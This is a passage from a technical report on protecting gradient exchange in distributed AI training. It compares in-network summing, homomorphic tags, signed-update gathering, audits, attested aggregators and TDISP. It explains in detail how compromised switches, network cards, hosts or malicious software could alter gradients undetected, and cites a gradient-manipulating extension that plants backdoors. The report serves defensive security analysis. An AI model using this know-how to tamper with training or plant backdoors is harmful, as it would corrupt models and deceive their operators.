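5. Each process divides by the scaling factor and gets 5.79.

A smaller factor loses precision. With a factor of 10, the two values become 16 and 42, and the result is 5.8. A factor that is too large makes the sum overflow the 32-bit integers.

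SwitchML completed training runs with 16 processes 1.13 to 2.27 times as fast as NCCL over RDMA on four models whose training was limited by the network. Larger jobs would need a hierarchy, in which a switch in each rack adds up the rack's updates and sends the partial sum to a switch above it. Sapio and colleagues calculate that three levels could serve up to 3,600 processes, but they had no testbed large enough to test this.

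Commercial switches can do the same kind of addition. NVIDIA (2025) lists 3.6 teraflops for its NVLink 5 switch, which can combine numbers of 8 to 32 bits. The company says the sixth generation also supports in-network computing. These switches connect accelerators in a tightly coupled group, so the summing happens well before the data reaches a site's gateway.

An ordinary end-to-end tag can't authenticate a sum computed in transit. Suppose three processes tag the values 2, 5 and 1 and send them to a switch, which adds them. The receivers need a tag for 8, but no process has computed 8, so none has tagged it. The switch could forward the three original tags, but the receivers couldn't check them without the three original values, and sending those as well would undo the saving in traffic. If the switch has a key and tags the 8 itself, the protection becomes hop-by-hop, and a compromised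 switch can send 80 with a valid tag.

When a job starts in SwitchML's RDMA version, the training processes give the switch their connection numbers, starting sequence numbers and memory keys. The switch uses these to write the sum directly into the processes' memory, so the other endpoint of the receiving network card's connection is in effect the switch rather than another training process.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification Update* lists security and in-network collectives (operations such as all-reduce performed inside the network) among the areas of the standard. The two are hard to combine on the same packets because the security layer encrypts the gradients, and a switch has to read them to add them. An operator who wanted both would probably have to give the switch the domain key, which in direct or cluster mode would let the switch forge packets from any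 member.

### Encrypted gradients that a switch can add

Sapio and colleagues treat encryption as outside the scope of SwitchML but discuss it briefly in an appendix. They first suggest that operators might forgo encryption for training traffic, given the gain in speed. Otherwise, the switch could decrypt each packet and encrypt the result, which they expect to take substantial resources. Their last suggestion is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. In the Paillier scheme, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. They leave this approach to future work.

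Re-encryption at the switch has the same weakness as every other hop-by-hop scheme. Paillier suits these switches poorly because multiplying its ciphertexts means multiplying very long numbers, and *NET-SA* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmable switches don't support multiplication at all.

*HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) describes a way to hide the numbers with much less overhead. Each process adds a pseudorandom number to its value, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as in ordinary computer integers. The switch needs no hardware changes to add the disguised values. The processes arrange their pseudorandom numbers so that nearly all of them cancel in the sum.

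Take the values 2, 5 and 1 again, with arithmetic modulo 16 and the random numbers 9, 4 and 14. Each process adds its own random number and subtracts the next process's, except the last, which only adds:

- first process: 2 + 9 − 4 = 7
- second process: 5 + 4 − 14 = −5, which is 11 modulo 16
- third process: 1 + 14 = 15

The switch adds 7, 11 and 15 to get 33, which is 1 modulo 16. Only the first random number, 9, is left in this total, so each process subtracts it and gets −8, which is 8 modulo 16. However many processes take part, each has to subtract only that one random number, which it can compute from shared keys. The keys change with every all-reduce, so the same gradient looks different each time.

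Floating-point numbers need another method, so HEAR multiplies them by a random factor that must be the same for every process at a given position in the update. With a factor of 3, the values 1.5 and 2.5 become 4.5 and 7.5. The switch adds them to get 12, and the processes divide by 3 to get 4. This gives weaker secrecy than the integer method, because two processes that hold the same value send the same ciphertext. It also loses a little precision and requires the switch to use modified floating-point arithmetic with two extra exponent bits.

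HEAR's encryption does not protect integrity, as Chrapek and colleagues state. In the integer example, a switch that adds 3 to the encrypted total sends 4 instead of 1. The processes subtract 9 and get 11, which is 3 more than the correct sum. With floats, the switch can flip the sign of every encrypted total without learning any of the gradients. The decrypted gradients will then have the opposite sign too, and training would push the model's parameters in the wrong direction.

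The same is true of secure aggregation in federated learning, where clients disguise their updates so that a server learns only the total. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SealAgg* that disguising the updates doesn't prevent a malicious server from tampering with the total. Ren and colleagues openly accept a similar risk in NET-SA, where a programmable switch adds up the secret seeds that clients use to disguise their gradients, and a server uses that sum to remove the disguise. They rely on the internet provider's reputation and on the fact that only an administrator can change the switch's program. Neither would help if an attacker took over the administrator's account.

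### Tags that can be added

A normal MAC is designed so that nobody without the key can turn valid tags into a new valid tag. A homomorphic MAC deliberately relaxes this rule for a few chosen operations (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023, *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*). If addition is one of them, a switch can add the messages and add their tags, and the summed tag will be valid for the summed message.

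Chrapek and colleagues discuss such a MAC as an addition to HEAR. For a ciphertext c, the sender computes

tag = (s − c)/Z mod p,

where p is a prime number, Z is a secret that stays the same, and s is a secret key used for only one value. The switch adds all the ciphertexts to get c_total and all the tags to get tag_total. Each receiver then checks that

sum of all s = c_total + tag_total × Z (mod p).

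With p = 101 and Z = 7, a process with c = 10 and s = 45 has the tag (45 − 10)/7 = 5, and another with c = 20 and s = 62 has the tag (62 − 20)/7 = 6. The switch sends the sum of the c values, 30, and the sum of the tags, 11. The check passes because the keys add up to 45 + 62 = 107 and 30 + 11 × 7 is also 107, which is 6 modulo 101.

If the switch changes the 30 to 31, the right side becomes 7 instead of 6 and the receivers reject the total. To get 31 accepted, the switch would have to replace the tag total 11 with 83, since 31 + 83 × 7 = 612, which is 6 modulo 101. It can't calculate 83 without knowing Z. A guess would succeed about once in 100 attempts here, and about once in 2^64 with a 64-bit prime.

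This scheme has the same form as the toy MAC from the beginning of the report, which multiplied the message by a fixed secret a and added a secret b. Here a is −1/Z and b is s/Z, and b changes with every value. The tags can be added because multiplying and adding preserve sums. HMAC has no such structure. AES-GCM has a related one, but it works for exclusive-or rather than ordinary addition, so it doesn't help with gradients.

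The receivers need the sum of every process's one-time keys. In a job with a thousand processes, computing this sum would take a thousand calculations per value. Chrapek and colleagues avoid this by making the keys cancel in the same way as the random numbers in the encryption.

Data volume is a bigger obstacle. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that the tags might add more than 200 percent to the traffic with a 64-bit prime. A 64-bit tag on every 32-bit value alone adds 200 percent. In-network aggregation would then need at least 6U per process instead of 2U, which is more than the 4U of an ordinary ring. This MAC exceeds the limit in their own design rules, under which encryption should at most double the data because anything more would cancel the benefit of adding in the network.

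The overhead is so high because each value has its own tag. One tag can cover a whole packet if the processes share a secret multiplier for each position in it. Suppose the multipliers are 3 and 8, and the two processes now send pairs of values:

- (10, 4) with one-time key 45: 3 × 10 + 8 × 4 + 45 = 107, so the tag is 6
- (20, 1) with one-time key 62: 3 × 20 + 8 × 1 + 62 = 130, so the tag is 29

The switch sends the totals (30, 5) and 35. A receiver computes 3 × 30 + 8 × 5 + 107 = 237, which equals 35 modulo 101, so it accepts the totals. SwitchML's largest packets contain 1,024 bytes of values, so one 8-byte tag would add less than 1 percent. That would remove the objection about traffic, but the switch would still need to handle the longer tag field.

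### Later schemes and their limits

Chrapek and colleagues knew of no homomorphic MAC for floating-point numbers. Such a MAC is difficult because floating-point addition rounds its results, so the total depends on the order in which the switch adds the values, while the tags add up exactly and match only the exact sum. In SwitchML's method, the processes first convert their gradients to integers, so the sum is exact and the tags can match it. This doesn't help with switches that add floats directly.

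With integers, the check fails when the total overflows. In the HEAR example, the ciphertexts 7, 11 and 15 add up to 33, but the switch reports 1 because it counts modulo 16. The tags would match 33, not 1. To use both methods together, the switch has to keep the full total, which takes about 42 bits for a thousand 32-bit values. The scheme in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) has the same restriction. Two servers add up the clients' tags in the same way as their updates, and each client compares the summed tag with one it computes from the total it received. The comparison fails if the sum overflows.

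These MACs also fail if any process gives the shared secret Z to the switch. The switch can then change any total by adding an amount d to the ciphertexts and subtracting d/Z from the tags, without needing any of the one-time keys. The check therefore protects honest processes only against a dishonest switch that has no help from another process. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) uses authenticators that can be combined even though they are made under different keys, and each client can check the total independently.

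A failed check can also reveal information. In *RAIN* (2026), several servers shuffle and add disguised updates. The scheme addresses an attack in which a malicious server alters a few entries and learns something from which checks fail. RAIN attaches one-time MACs and checks them as the data moves between servers, so an altered entry never reaches the addition, and the protocol stops at the first failure. For a company training on its own machines, this leak probably matters less than the risk of a single bad entry halting the job.

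Like any other tags, these tags don't detect a harmful contribution that its sender tagged correctly. Averaging rules that limit outliers could reduce the damage, but they need to compare individual updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* notes that it is unclear whether such rules can work with existing secure aggregation methods, which mostly compute simple sums.

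### Gathering signed updates

The simplest way to restore end-to-end checks is to stop adding in transit. Each site sends its signed update to all the others, and every site checks the signatures and does the addition itself. With N sites, each one sends N − 1 updates and receives N − 1, so its traffic is

2(N − 1)U,

compared with 4U(N − 1)/N for a ring. Gathering therefore takes N/2 times as much traffic. With two sites, the two methods cost exactly the same. With four sites, gathering doubles the traffic, and with a thousand participants it would multiply it by 500.

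With a 20-gigabyte update and a link of 400 gigabits per second, each of four sites would spend 1.2 seconds receiving updates, compared with 0.6 seconds in a ring. With ten sites, the times are 3.6 and 0.72 seconds. Whether the extra time matters depends on how often the sites exchange updates. It would hardly affect a job that does so every few minutes.

All the sites have to add the updates in the same order and at the same precision. Otherwise rounding will give them slightly different sums, and their models will drift apart. In return, each site can inspect every update before using it, leave out one that looks wrong, and keep the signature as evidence. Within a site, the processes can still use a ring or summing switches, provided the other sites accept the site's total as its update.

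### Committing first and auditing later

When there are too many participants to gather their gradients individually, they can publish hashes of their gradients before summing them and check the result afterwards. Gorbunov and colleagues use this approach for training among strangers.

An all-reduce in which each participant combines one part of the update for everybody is easier to check than a ring. The traffic is the same, 4U(N − 1)/N, but each participant sends its contributions directly to the participants that add them, so an ordinary end-to-end tag can protect each contribution in transit. If the result for one part is wrong, it is also clear which participant was responsible for adding it.

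The participants still need to check that addition without collecting all the contributions. Gorbunov and colleagues' method relies on the fact that the differences between a set of numbers and their average always add up to zero. Their own averaging rule also limits outliers, but the idea is easier to follow with a plain average. Suppose three participants contribute (2, 1), (5, 3) and (2, 2), whose average is (3, 2). The check then goes like this:

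1. The participant that computed the average publishes a hash of it.
2. The group jointly draws a random vector, say (4, −3).
3. Each participant subtracts the average from its own contribution, multiplies the result by the random vector, and publishes the single number it gets. The first has (−1, −1), which gives 4 × (−1) − 3 × (−1) = −1. The others get 5 and −4.
4. Everyone adds these numbers. The total is 0, so the average passes.

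If the participant had announced (4, 2) instead, the three numbers would have been −5, 1 and −8, which add up to −12. It could have escaped detection by shifting the average by (3, 4), because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, but only if it had known the random vector in advance, which is why it has to publish its hash first. With real gradients, rounding leaves the total close to zero rather than exactly zero, so the participants have to tolerate small differences.

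This check lets the participants catch a wrong sum before they change the model. A false contribution may still get through, because only the random recomputation of gradients can expose it, and that covers a few participants at each step. If the chance of being checked is 1 percent per step, an attacker who cheats in 100 steps has a 37 percent chance of going undetected, and one who cheats in 300 steps has about a 5 percent chance. By the time an attacker is caught, the false gradients are in the model, and the group has to go back to an earlier checkpoint to remove them.

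For ten sites, the extra traffic is only kilobytes. Delay is likely to be a bigger problem between distant sites, because the participants have to exchange several rounds of short messages in every step.

### Trusting an attested aggregator

The sites can also send their updates to one server and trust it to add them correctly. Each site's connection ends inside a protected environment on the server, where the operating system and the server's owner can't interfere with the program. Before sending anything, the site checks an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running there. The server verifies each site's tag, adds the updates, and tags the total separately for each site.

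Each site sends one update and receives one total, so its traffic is 2U, as with a summing switch. The server's traffic is 2NU. With ten sites and 20-gigabyte updates, the server receives 200 gigabytes and sends another 200. At 3.2 terabits per second in each direction, each transfer takes half a second. Operators can divide the work among several servers, but Sapio and colleagues point out that this can double the number of machines and the network capacity a job needs.

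Suitable hardware exists. *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* describes a mode for machines with eight H100 or H200 GPUs that puts the GPUs and the four switches between them inside one protected virtual machine. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but the mode does not encrypt the links between them. On the newer HGX B200 and B300 machines, NVIDIA supports protected computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypts those links.

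Attesting every switch in a network would be harder. Chrapek and colleagues expect that network devices running the addition in protected environments would have difficulty keeping up with link speeds. The devices that will take part in a sum may also not be known in advance, so every device that might take part would need keys.

Attestation replaces trust in the server's operator with trust in the hardware. Bontekoe and colleagues note that users still have to assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware or broken it undetected, and that researchers have broken trusted execution environments before. An aggregator is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can choose the total for every site at once.

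The table compares the traffic that each site sends and receives in one exchange.

| Method | Formula | 2 sites | 4 sites | 10 sites | Who could falsify the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with tags between neighbours | 4U(N − 1)/N | 2U | 3U | 3.6U | Any site |
| Signed updates, summed locally | 2(N − 1)U | 2U | 6U | 18U | Nobody else, since each site does its own addition |
| Hashes first, audit afterwards | 4U(N − 1)/N, plus hashes | 2U | 3U | 3.6U | The site that adds a part, but the others can detect it |
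| Attested aggregator | 2U, and 2NU at the server | 2U | 2U | 2U | Whoever breaks the server's hardware protection |
| Summing switch, one 64-bit tag per 32-bit value | 6U or more | 6U | 6U | 6U | The switch, if a site gives it the secret Z |

With two sites, gathering signed updates takes no more traffic than summing them in transit. With three or four, the extra traffic may well be worthwhile, because each site can check the others' updates without relying on special hardware or a later audit.

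## What a compromised gateway, switch or network card can still change

An attacker can alter a gradient only by controlling a device that handles it. For each device and scheme, the table shows whether an attacker who controls only that device can change a gradient without causing any check to fail.

| Compromised device | MACsec on every link | IPsec between gateways | Tags between NICs | Tags between training processes |
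|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre tap | No | Only inside a site | No | No |
| Switch or router | Yes | Only inside a site | No | No |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NIC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it can't reach the key or the checked data |
| Host operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless hardware protects the process's memory |
| Training process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers assume that, under each scheme, receivers reject any message with a missing or wrong tag, and that the attacker has no stolen keys. A fibre tap here means a device spliced into a cable that can change data as well as copy it.

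### Switches and gateways

The IPsec column is the easiest to misread, because IPsec gateways don't protect all of a job's gradients. Gradients that stay within a site never reach a gateway, so they never get an authentication tag. In a job that spans several sites, these gradients can be most of the traffic, because each site often sends the others only the sum of its gradients.

Suppose three processes at site A hold the values 2, 5 and 1. A switch at site A changes the 5 to 50 on its way to the process that adds them, so the site's total becomes 53 instead of 8. Gateway A encrypts and tags the 53, and gateway B accepts it. The switch has changed the model at both sites, even though nobody tampered with the link between them. A router between the sites can't do the same, because it has only the encrypted packet.

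With MACsec on every link, a tap on a cable can't change gradient messages, but every switch and router can still change those passing through it, because MACsec ends at each one.

A compromised gateway can't change gradients undetected if the NICs or training processes have already tagged them, because the tag inside the gateway's own encryption was made with a key the gateway doesn't have. This protection doesn't cover switches that add up gradients, since they have to change the data.

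The last column covers only the gradients. If a job tags its gradients but leaves its other messages unprotected, a switch may still be able to change the gradients indirectly. PyTorch's distributed features run the workloads they receive without checking where they came from. A switch that alters one of these workloads in transit could cause malicious code to run in a training process, and that code could tag false gradients with the process's real key. Taranov warns of a similar attack on RDMA, in which anyone who can alter packets carrying memory pages that contain code can inject code into the receiving machine. Operators who tag gradients in the training process therefore also need to authenticate setup messages, code and checkpoints. Adding MACsec or NIC-to-NIC tags at a lower layer would cover much of this traffic.

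### Router intrusions in 2026

Attackers do take over large routers. On 30 August 2026, the incident response firm Sygnia published an investigation of a group it calls Fire Ant, which had compromised Cisco routers running IOS XR, an operating system for carrier and data centre networks. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

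The investigation began because one router had a tunnel with no configuration entry or change history. Sygnia traced the tunnel to an old Linux machine, from which the attackers were probing connected networks. The routers contained malware written for IOS XR. One component forwarded a log message only if it contained the word "Health". Another hid the tunnel from administrators who inspected the router's settings.

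The attackers also recorded packets on several Cisco devices and uploaded the recordings to outside servers. They collected passwords on a server that checks administrators' logins. *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers* (Greig, 2026) reports that such servers also authorise administrators' commands and record what they do, so the attackers could make their activity hard to distinguish from legitimate work.

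Sygnia observed traffic capture, credential theft and log suppression. The accounts by The Hacker News, Greig and Jones do not report that the attackers altered any traffic in transit, and they do not mention AI training. Sygnia saw only scanning and connection attempts on the connected networks. It did not establish how the attackers first got in or name the victims. It sees a strong overlap with UNC3886, an espionage group linked to China, but does not conclusively attribute the activity to that group. Sygnia's director of incident response calls the activity "most consistent with long-term espionage" (Jones, 2026, *State-linked actor targets Cisco routers for espionage*).

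Attackers who recorded packets inside a router had access to traffic after link encryption had ended. Changing gradients there would be harder, because large routers forward packets in dedicated chips, and malware in the control software can copy some packets much more easily than it can edit chosen ones at hundreds of gigabits per second. But an attacker would need to edit only a few packets per training step, so speed alone isn't a reliable defence. In 2023, Cisco Talos' *State-sponsored campaigns target global network infrastructure* described attackers manipulating as well as copying traffic on compromised network equipment. This makes altered gradients plausible but isn't evidence that anyone has altered them.

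The log suppression matters when choosing a scheme. MACsec ports and IPsec gateways count failed checks, and an operator may rely on those counts to detect an attack, but malware like Fire Ant's could keep them from leaving the router. If a NIC or training process does the check, the machine at the end of the path logs the failure, and the router can't control that log.

The stolen credentials weaken the table's assumption that the attacker controls only one device, because one administrator's password may give access to many routers. An attacker who controlled every switch and gateway could change any gradient unnoticed under MACsec or gateway IPsec, but not if the NICs or the training processes tagged it.

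### Stolen router configurations

A second warning came in July 2026 from 19 agencies in 13 countries. NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026) describes how Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service copies configuration files from routers around the world. The group mostly looks for devices that accept default or common passwords for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. It occasionally exploits known software flaws, including one from 2008. The sectors most at risk include communications, energy, defence and finance. The advisory reports theft of configurations and credentials but no altered traffic.

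A stolen configuration can change answers in the table. Operators sometimes set up MACsec or IPsec by entering the same secret on both routers in advance, which makes it part of the configuration. NSA warns that some Cisco password formats leave passwords readable or easy to recover. If an attacker had a link's long-term MACsec secret and a tap on its cable, the tap could compute valid tags, and the "No" in the first cell would become "Yes". With IPsec, the attacker would also have to get between the gateways during tunnel setup and impersonate each one to the other.

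Ordinary maintenance would prevent most of the intrusions that the NSA describes. The advisory recommends restricting which machines can manage a router, updating or retiring old equipment, and replacing SNMP versions 1 and 2 with version 3, which encrypts and authenticates its messages.

Operators who lease capacity from a telecom company also depend on that company's maintenance. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups focus on major telecom providers' large backbone routers and edge routers. This is a good reason to use IPsec between sites rather than MACsec that ends at the carrier's routers.

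### Injected RDMA requests

An attacker doesn't need to control a device on the path to tamper with an RDMA connection that has no cryptographic tags. Rothenberger and colleagues showed in 2021 that another machine on the same network could impersonate one end of a connection, insert packets into it and access memory without permission. They found ten vulnerabilities and carried out six attacks, according to slides from the OpenFabrics Alliance.

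In NeVerMore, Taranov and colleagues extended this result to ordinary users. They assumed an attacker who can't read the victim's traffic and has to guess the connection's numbers. An attacker with administrator rights on one machine could insert requests into a connection between two others. On a shared machine, a user with no special rights could insert requests into any RDMA connection on the same NIC, including the operating system kernel's connections. The attack worked on InfiniBand and RDMA over Ethernet.

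Taranov and colleagues ran IPsec between two Mellanox network cards and found that it stopped a remote attacker from inserting requests, but not a local one. The sending card used the same IPsec key for every program's traffic to a given address, so it gave the attacker's packets valid tags too. An RDMA packet includes the number of its destination connection but not its source connection, so the receiving card couldn't distinguish the attacker's program from the legitimate one.

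A valid tag from a NIC therefore identifies the card but not necessarily the program that sent the message. This matters little if only one job runs on the machine. On a shared machine, the operator can give each user a separate virtual card with its own address and key, a setup that Taranov and colleagues' attack doesn't cover. They also suggest adding the sender's connection number to each packet or using a secure transport with a key for each connection, such as sRDMA.

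The NeVerMore experiments targeted remote storage rather than training. An attacker able to insert requests could read and change data on remote disks without permission. Such storage can also hold a training job's checkpoints, and altering a checkpoint changes the model without modifying any gradients in transit.

Taranov and colleagues also forged the notices that tell a network card to slow down because of congestion. This cut one connection's throughput from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. IPsec stops these forgeries when they come from other machines, but false requests to disconnect got through even with IPsec on. The test cards kept the connection open, but the applications acted on the request and closed it themselves.

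### The network card as a trusted party

NIC-to-NIC tags protect gradients from changes made between the two network cards, but not from changes made by the cards themselves. Suppose the sending accelerator's memory holds a gradient value of 5. A compromised sending card can read the 5, put 50 in the packet and compute a valid tag for it. A compromised receiving card can verify the tag on a packet containing 5 and then write 50 into memory. In both cases the network delivers the packet unchanged and the tag is valid, so a log of failed checks would not reveal the change.

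In Ultra Ethernet, the only trusted part of the network card is the part that stores keys and does the cryptography. The rest of the card copies data from memory and passes it to the cryptographic unit, which tags whatever it receives. An attacker who controls the copying engine can therefore still change a gradient before it is tagged, without learning the key.

Keeping the key in a separate unit still limits the damage, because an attacker without the key can alter only the traffic that passes through the compromised card and can't forge packets from other members of the domain.

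One compromised network card gives an attacker a lot of influence over the model. In a ring all-reduce with 1,000 processes, each process sends 999 of the 1,000 chunks to its neighbour during the adding pass, and most of these chunks already contain other processes' contributions. If all 999 pass through the compromised card, it can change the final sum for 99.9 percent of the model's parameters. The all-reduce then delivers the altered sum to every process, so the attacker doesn't need to reach the other machines.

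DPUs are probably easier to attack than simpler cards, because their operating system, updates and remote management can have the same kinds of flaws as a server's. On rented machines, the cloud provider often controls the DPU and uses it to keep customers' networks apart. A customer who then relies on NIC-to-NIC tags is trusting the provider with the gradients.

Tags between training processes can remove the need to trust the network card, because the card can't make a valid tag without the processes' key. But a compromised card may still be able to replace a chunk in memory after the process has checked its tag.

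The process can close the buffer to further writes, which stops an outsider who sends forged RDMA packets. If it does this by cancelling the buffer's RDMA memory key, a compromised card can still write to the buffer, because the card itself enforces that key. To stop the card, the process needs a barrier that the card doesn't control.

Most servers can limit which memory a network card reaches by using an IOMMU, a unit that checks each device's memory accesses against a list kept by the operating system. However, operators often let the network card and the accelerator exchange data directly through a PCIe switch for speed, and this traffic can bypass the IOMMU. It is safer to copy the data into memory that the card can't address, then check and use that copy, though the copying takes some of the accelerator's memory bandwidth.

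The process also has to keep its keys in memory that the card cannot reach. A card that can read the keys can compute valid tags for any message, and a card that can write anywhere in host memory could replace parts of the operating system or the training program. It would then be as powerful as the host operating system, and the table's row for the host operating system would apply.

### PCIe encryption and TDISP

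Confidential computing provides a stronger barrier than the IOMMU alone. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, called a confidential VM, so that the host's operating system can't read or alter the data. The NIC normally stays outside this protected area. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that software in the VM encrypts the data, for example with TLS, before copying it to a staging buffer that the NIC can read.

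If the encryption includes authentication tags, a compromised card can't change the gradients unnoticed. But a gradient has to go from the accelerator to the VM and then to the staging buffer before the card can send it, so the job loses the direct transfers that make RDMA fast.

TDISP, the PCIe standard that Hoefler and colleagues suggest using alongside Ultra Ethernet's tags, restores direct access by bringing the card into the protected area. In outline, it works as follows:

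1. The card proves its identity with a certificate from its manufacturer and sends signed measurements, which are hashes of the firmware it is running.
2. The card and the host's PCIe port agree on keys. From then on, a feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the packets between them and adds tags.
3. The card locks its configuration. If the host's operating system tries to change a locked setting, the card leaves the protected state.
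4. The VM compares the measurements and configuration with the values it expects. If it accepts them, the processor lets the card read and write the VM's protected memory.

*Hazel* (2025) uses TDISP and IDE in a secure storage system to extend trust to the local machine's DPU, use the DPU's accelerators, and support direct transfers between storage and GPU memory. A training job could benefit similarly, though direct transfers between a NIC and an accelerator would need support in both devices and the host.

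IDE prevents a device attached to the PCIe connection from changing a gradient between the card and the processor. It can protect data hop by hop or end to end. In hop-by-hop mode, each PCIe link has its own key, so a PCIe switch in the middle decrypts the data and could alter it. In end-to-end mode, only the two ends hold the key, so the switch can't change the packets it forwards without being detected. An operator who doesn't trust the PCIe switch needs end-to-end mode.

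TDISP gives the VM evidence of which card it is using and what firmware the card started with, then lets that card access protected memory. The operator still has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys, the chip and the firmware. If the approved firmware has a flaw, the card will still pass attestation, and an attacker can exploit the flaw afterwards. With a DPU, the measurements also have to cover the card's operating system and the programs running on it, since any of them may handle the gradients.

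An operator who tags the data in the VM and doesn't use TDISP gives up speed but doesn't have to trust the NIC. TDISP avoids that slowdown but requires trusting the card, and the table's answer for NIC-to-NIC tags is still "Yes". An operator can also combine the two, using TDISP for fast direct transfers and a process-level tag on every chunk. The tag can then catch changes as long as the card can't reach the keys or the checked copies.

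Confidential computing on a GPU may not cover the network. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists what it covers on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation: the processor, GPU memory, the PCIe link between them and the NVLink connections between GPUs, but not the network card. The VM and the GPU must both pass attestation before the GPU releases its session keys, but this doesn't verify a network card that later carries the gradients to another machine.

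CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has described three flaws in the IDE specification itself, involving reordered packets, a response accepted after a timeout, and packets left over from before a key change. In each case, specially crafted traffic on the PCIe connection could lead a receiver to use stale or incorrect data. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, has drafted a correction. The risk is probably small for most clusters. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the severity of the reordering flaw at 1.8 out of 10 and limits it to attackers with local or physical access to the bus.

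Stale data on the PCIe link to a network card could replace the current gradient with an old one. NIC-to-NIC tags wouldn't detect this, because the sending card creates its tag after the data has crossed its PCIe link, and the receiving card checks the tag before the data crosses the next one. A process-to-process tag that covers the training step and chunk number would reveal the old gradient on either side.

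### The host operating system and the training process

On an ordinary machine, the host operating system can defeat process-to-process tags because it controls the process's memory. It can change a gradient before the process tags it, change the sum after the process has checked the incoming tags, or read the key. In a confidential VM, the host operating system can't do any of this directly, but the operating system inside the VM still can. The job's owner must therefore trust the VM's operating system, which the owner can choose and measure.

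The hardware can also be attacked. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs, and point out that taking over the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. They describe NVIDIA's design as proprietary and hard for outsiders to inspect. The design's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip package to probe the connections inside.

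Malicious code in the training process can alter gradients even more simply. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a harmful extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs and trains models. The extension can change gradients after the process computes them and before the optimizer uses them. It amplified the effect of poisoned training examples so strongly that a single example could plant a backdoor with a success rate above 97 percent on three image datasets. Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension.

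If a malicious software package alters gradients before the exchange, the altered gradients still get valid tags. Signing the package wouldn't necessarily help, because a signature shows who published it but not what it does to gradients. An attacker who gets the package onto every machine in a job also defeats any comparison between processes that relies on most of them being honest.

### What no tag prevents

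A switch can drop or delay messages under every scheme, and it can slow a job by misusing congestion fields that the authentication tags don't cover. A corrupted endpoint can sign false updates with its own key, and these may not alert the operator the way a stalled job does.

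## How keys are tied to the right workload

A valid authentication tag shows that the sender had a particular key. To conclude that an update came from rank 12 of a certain job, the receiver must also rely on the check made before that key was issued. In most schemes, that check identifies hardware rather than a program.

| Scheme | What the key stands for | Who decides who gets it |
|---|---|---|
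| MACsec with a pre-shared key | A port on one link | Whoever configures the two devices |
| MACsec with 802.1X certificates | A device | The authority that certifies devices |
| IPsec with IKEv2 | Usually a gateway | The certificate authority, or whoever enters a shared secret |
| Ultra Ethernet secure domain | A group of network cards (NICs) | The domain's management service |
| Workload certificate | A running program | The certificate authority and whoever sets its rules |
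| Attested key | Approved code on a genuine chip | The chip's manufacturer and whoever lists the approved code |

### Keys for ports and gateways

MACsec ports get their keys through the MACsec Key Agreement protocol, defined in a separate standard, IEEE 802.1X. Both ports start with the same long-term secret and derive two keys from it, one to authenticate the protocol's messages and one to encrypt new keys. They exchange random identifiers and counters so each can detect whether the other is present or someone is replaying old messages. One port then generates the session key that will protect the frames, encrypts it and sends it to the other.

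An operator can enter the long-term secret on both devices by hand. Using the same secret on every link saves work, but it creates a group key that lets any port impersonate any other. With 802.1X certificates, the device proves its identity to an authentication server before the switch opens the port. In the process, the device and the server derive a secret, which the server passes to the switch. The certificate usually identifies a device, so a machine that runs three jobs uses the same MACsec keys for all of them.

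IPsec gateways normally use a protocol called IKEv2:

1. The gateways exchange random numbers and temporary public keys, from which both calculate the same shared secret.
2. Each sends its name, its certificate and a signature that covers its own temporary key and the other's random number.
3. Each checks the signature and looks up which address ranges the other may use.
4. They derive the IPsec keys from the shared secret.

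The signature stops an attacker between the gateways from substituting other temporary keys. But the address ranges in step 3 may cover a whole site, and the tunnel accepts traffic from any program at an address in those ranges, so gateway B can verify that a packet came through gateway A, but not which job sent it.

Requesting a MACsec-capable device from Kubernetes doesn't identify the workload. In the design by Inavolu and Hasan, the scheduler gives a device that supports RDMA and MACsec to any job that requests both, including another team's test job. The scheduler compares hardware attributes but doesn't verify who is running the program or who is at the other end of the cable. Their slides don't describe how the ports agree on MACsec keys.

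### Who belongs to a secure domain

In Ultra Ethernet, a management service creates each secure domain, admits NICs to it, gives them the domain key and later removes them. The service can be part of the software that launches jobs. It must make sure every member has the current settings before any of them starts sending.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium leaves attestation, card authentication and key distribution to implementers, and its specification has no rules for deciding which cards to admit. One operator might check a card's certificate and firmware before releasing the domain key, while another might send the key to every address on a list. Both could comply with the specification, so a buyer needs to ask how the management service admits cards.

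The operator also has to connect the card's key to a program. In the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2* (2026), the job launcher adds an entry to the NIC's kernel driver that links operating system processes to a job's 24-bit JobID. The same entry can assign a secure domain. The NIC must prevent programs from using domains that aren't assigned to them.

This makes the connection only as reliable as the launcher and the driver. For example, operating systems reuse process numbers, so if neither the launcher nor the driver removes an old entry, an unrelated program could later get the same number and inherit access to the domain.

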